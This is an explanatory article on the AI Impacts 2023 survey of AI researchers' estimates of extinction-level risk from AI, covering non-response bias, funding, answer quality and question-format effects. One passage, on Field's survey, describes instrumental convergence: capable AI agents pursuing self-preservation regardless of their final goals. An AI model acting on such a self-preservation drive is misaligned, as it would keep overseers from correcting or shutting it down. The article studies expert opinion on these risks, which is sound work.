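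Comparing a person's estimate with a median can also make a common answer look unusual. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question, so the lower end of Hinton's range is an ordinary answer, even though he looks like an outlier next to "researchers say 5%". Zero was also a common answer. Grace told TIME that looking only at "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" gives quite a different picture of what researchers think.

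### Writing the 2023 result in one sentence

If the 5% in the typical headline, "Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity", comes from the five-outcome question, an accurate version has to identify the respondents, state that the question assumed HLMI would exist, and describe the outcome in the question's own words. It should also call the 5% a median and give some idea of the spread of answers.

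It also needs the year, because the 2023 survey is no longer the newest one with published results. AI Impacts has now released findings from its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. With all of this included, the sentence could read:

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked them to assume that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the probability that the long-run effect on humanity will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer among the 2,704 who responded was 5%, and 38% of them gave 10% or more.

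That is too long for a headline. "Most AI researchers in 2023 survey saw at least a 5% risk of 'extremely bad' outcome from human-beating AI" is short enough, and it is accurate because 58% of respondents put the risk at 5% or more. That question mentions extinction only as an example in brackets, so a writer who wants to give the word more prominence should use the general question instead, and keep "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" next to it.

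## Who answered, and how much thought the answers reflect

AI Impacts emailed its 2023 survey to researchers at 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The rate in 2022 was 17%. Since early 2024, critics have argued that respondents are not typical of the field and that they answer without much thought. AI Impacts replied in its FAQ and in the journal version of the 2023 paper, both from October 2025.

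### People who started and gave up

In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey. In its FAQ, AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% who left early were the least worried respondents, and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

That settles the matter for 2023 but not for 2022, when only 73% finished the survey and 559 of 738 respondents answered the five-outcome question. If everyone who skipped the question was less worried than everyone who answered it, the median for all 738 would be the 34th-percentile answer among the 559, which could easily be below 5%.

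The FAQ's calculation also leaves out 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and left without answering. They could look at three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. If all 492 would have put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share giving 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall below 5%. But if at least one in ten of them would have given 5% or more, the median would not change.

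### People who never started

AI Impacts tried to get a broad response. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts sent at least four reminders. In a pilot, offering $50 substantially raised the response rate, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone. The emails named some of the organisers and linked to past surveys, which could have given recipients a clearer idea of what the survey was about. However, AI Impacts tested different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on response rates.

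A 15% response rate is normal for a mailing of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that predicts about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. But a normal rate doesn't show that the 85% who didn't respond share the respondents' views.

It is possible to work out how different they would have to be. The arithmetic here is not AI Impacts' own, but it uses AI Impacts' figures. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5%. If *q* is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the share among everyone contacted is

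0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × *q*

If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would answer 5% or more, then fewer than half of all the researchers would, and the median would be below 5%. That 49% is nine percentage points below the share among respondents. At that threshold, about 17% of the researchers who would answer 5% or more would have taken part, compared with 13% of the others. Raising the median to 10% would take a larger gap, since 52% of non-respondents would have to give 10% or more, compared with 38% of respondents.

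Response rates commonly differ by as much as 17% versus 13%. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

These imbalances would distort the result only if the underrepresented groups had different opinions, and mostly they didn't. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both industry and academia, and 59% of highly cited respondents gave at least 5%, about the same share as among other respondents. Women expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the sample. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and gave a higher median on the extinction questions (10%), so correcting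 for their lower response rate would raise the overall median on those questions.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people, who get less email. The citation figures suggest she is right about who responds. Experience may also affect opinions, since only 48% of respondents with 20 or more years in their field gave at least 5%. But for experience alone to bring the median down, nearly all non-respondents would have to be veterans like these, which is very unlikely given that the median respondent had worked in their area for five years.

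More seriously, some people may decline the survey because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Twelve replied, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace writes that such motives could account for about 10% of non-response, though she thinks this unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents refused for this reason and would all have answered below 5%, and the rest were like respondents, *q* would be 52% and the median would not fall. The median would fall if the refusers made up more than about 16% of non-respondents, and twelve replies are far too few to tell 10% from 16%.

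Grace's best argument is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, so AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure. The argument does less to address the opposite worry, that people who find the subject silly deleted the survey invitation. The median is also insensitive here, because so many people answered exactly 5% that the share giving at least 5% could be 51% or 60% without changing it.

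The journal paper almost certainly misreports a figure that appears to undermine this argument. According to one table, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave an "extremely bad" outcome a more than 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. Another table puts the first group's median at 5%, which is impossible if the 71% is right. The two percentages would also account for about 1,000 people. That is nearly everyone in the sample who gave 10% or more, so there would be almost none among the roughly 1,000 respondents who had thought about the subject a moderate amount.

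On balance, a median slightly below 5% for everyone contacted is possible, but nothing in the available evidence makes it likely.

### Venues and funders

Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Both are far smaller than the six venues in the survey, so adding them would hardly have changed the median. Her objection is stronger as a point about expertise, because people who publish at technical venues know how AI systems work but don't necessarily know more than ethicists or social scientists about how those systems will affect society.

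Other critics pointed to the surveys' funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's work on AI, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk and with letting it set the agenda.

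Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if the funding came with an obligation to create it. This is a good answer to a charge of rigging the results, but funders can influence research without dishonesty, by supporting people who already want to ask about the things that worry the funders. That may well explain why a survey of AI researchers has four questions on extinction-level outcomes, but it doesn't explain how the researchers answered them.

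### How carefully people answered

The 2023 survey took about 16 minutes to complete. Dietterich told Scientific American he doubts that most respondents analyse the risks with any care, and the magazine noted that they don't have to justify their predictions. Dietterich would rather fund research into each risk and benefit. Van Erven, who regretted taking part, called the survey's vague notions of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems.

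Dietterich is surely right about the lack of analysis behind the answers. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought a great deal about the subject. That supports Grace's point that the sample was not full of campaigners, but it also means that nine in ten respondents had not made the subject a particular interest.

Severin Field's survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives similar evidence. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable agents will tend to pursue sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their final goals are. This idea is central to many arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

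Field also found that people who knew the concept were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation is weak (−0.23), and the sample included safety researchers, many from a fellowship he attended, who naturally know the terms and worry about the risks. Still, nothing here suggests that researchers worry because they don't know the arguments.

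Grace accepts that the forecasts are not very reliable. She thinks they are still worth collecting because people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried, and because policy decisions rest on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. Rough answers are good enough to correct the assumption that nobody was worried, but they are much weaker support for a particular number such as 5%.

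The forecasts of dates show how rough the answers can be. In 2023, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every *occupation* by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but they are about 70 years apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

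Different random groups answered the questions about tasks and about all occupations, so respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap between the answers. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that people asked about all occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks readers should mostly disregard the 2116 date.

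The gap matters for the five-outcome question because respondents are told to assume HLMI exists, and the survey defines HLMI by tasks. Someone who expects people to keep an advantage in some jobs for decades after HLMI may be picturing much weaker machines than the definition describes. Mowshowitz sees the same problem in the probability respondents give to a "more or less neutral" outcome, since machines that are better than people at everything would be very unlikely to leave the world as it was.

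Some respondents also gave impossible answers. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a 50% chance that a milestone is feasible within 10 years but only 30% within 20. AI Impacts discarded those answers. It could not screen the five-outcome question this way, because any five numbers that add up to 100 are valid. But removing 206 people would leave the median probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, even if they had all given the highest answers or all the lowest.

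### Percentages or odds

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more worrying experiment, surveying 912 college graduates to compare the public with participants in a forecasting tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates for AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of exactly six orders of magnitude from 2% would be 1 in 50 million.

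The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which of them affected the answers. It also doesn't show that the lower figure is what people really believe, because a list of very rare events could lower answers, just as a scale from 0 to 100 could raise them.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI has this problem:

- Someone who really means 0.0001% would enter 0 or 1, not 5. This is true of a person with a definite number in mind, but the graduates probably had only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely. Asked for percentages, half of them put extinction from any cause at 5% or more, although people from the same sample gave tiny odds in the follow-up.
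- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and these can't all be botched attempts at writing a minuscule number. This is a stronger point, at least for the highest answers. It is less help with 5%, which is where a vague "unlikely" might end up.
- People who have thought more about the subject should have come across other small probabilities and lowered their estimates, but their median on the extinction questions was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought less. This is real evidence, although worry may be the reason they thought about it so much.
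- To her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once. But *Public opinion about existential risk*, a review of earlier polls, describes a similar swing. Two surveys by Greenberg, each with more than 200 online participants and the same wording, produced medians of 1% and 0.00001%.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a member of the institute's staff argued that AI researchers use numbers every day and may be less swayed by a question's format than the public. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would make a massive difference. If asking for odds lowered researchers' answers only tenfold, the 5% would become 0.5%. AI Impacts already randomly varies the format of its questions about dates, and could do the same here by asking a random half of respondents for odds.

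A 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite offers a rough check on these estimates, using a question that didn't ask for numbers. In it, 36% of 327 authors from computational linguistics conferences agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. The survey covered a different group and asked a different question, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most AI researchers see a one-in-twenty chance of something as bad as extinction.

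### What other groups say

Estimates also depend heavily on who gives them.

| Group | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 ESPAI respondents | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| 59 attendees of an AI safety summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
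| 89 people at a Harvard book talk | March 2026 | As in ESPAI, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The two groups from 2026 show how much the answers can depend on who is asked. The summit was for leaders in work on existential risk, who have mostly chosen their careers because they think the danger is serious. The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares polled them before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Neither result suggests that AI researchers in general have become more worried since 2023.

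In the Harvard poll, people new to the subject changed their minds easily. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median estimate rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Many ESPAI respondents have also thought little about the subject, so their answers may change just as easily.

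Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). This seems to conflict with ESPAI's results, but the article's headline overstates the finding, because someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts also reports that the survey's response rate was only 4%, so non-response is an even bigger concern than it is for ESPAI.

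The 2022 tournament came closest to the careful analysis Dietterich wants. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, spent months exchanging arguments with experts and could earn money for persuading others. Few people changed their minds, and the experts' median probability of extinction from AI ended up about eight times the superforecasters'. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, so they were not a neutral sample either. On the 38 tournament questions that could be checked by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well, and both had underestimated progress in AI.
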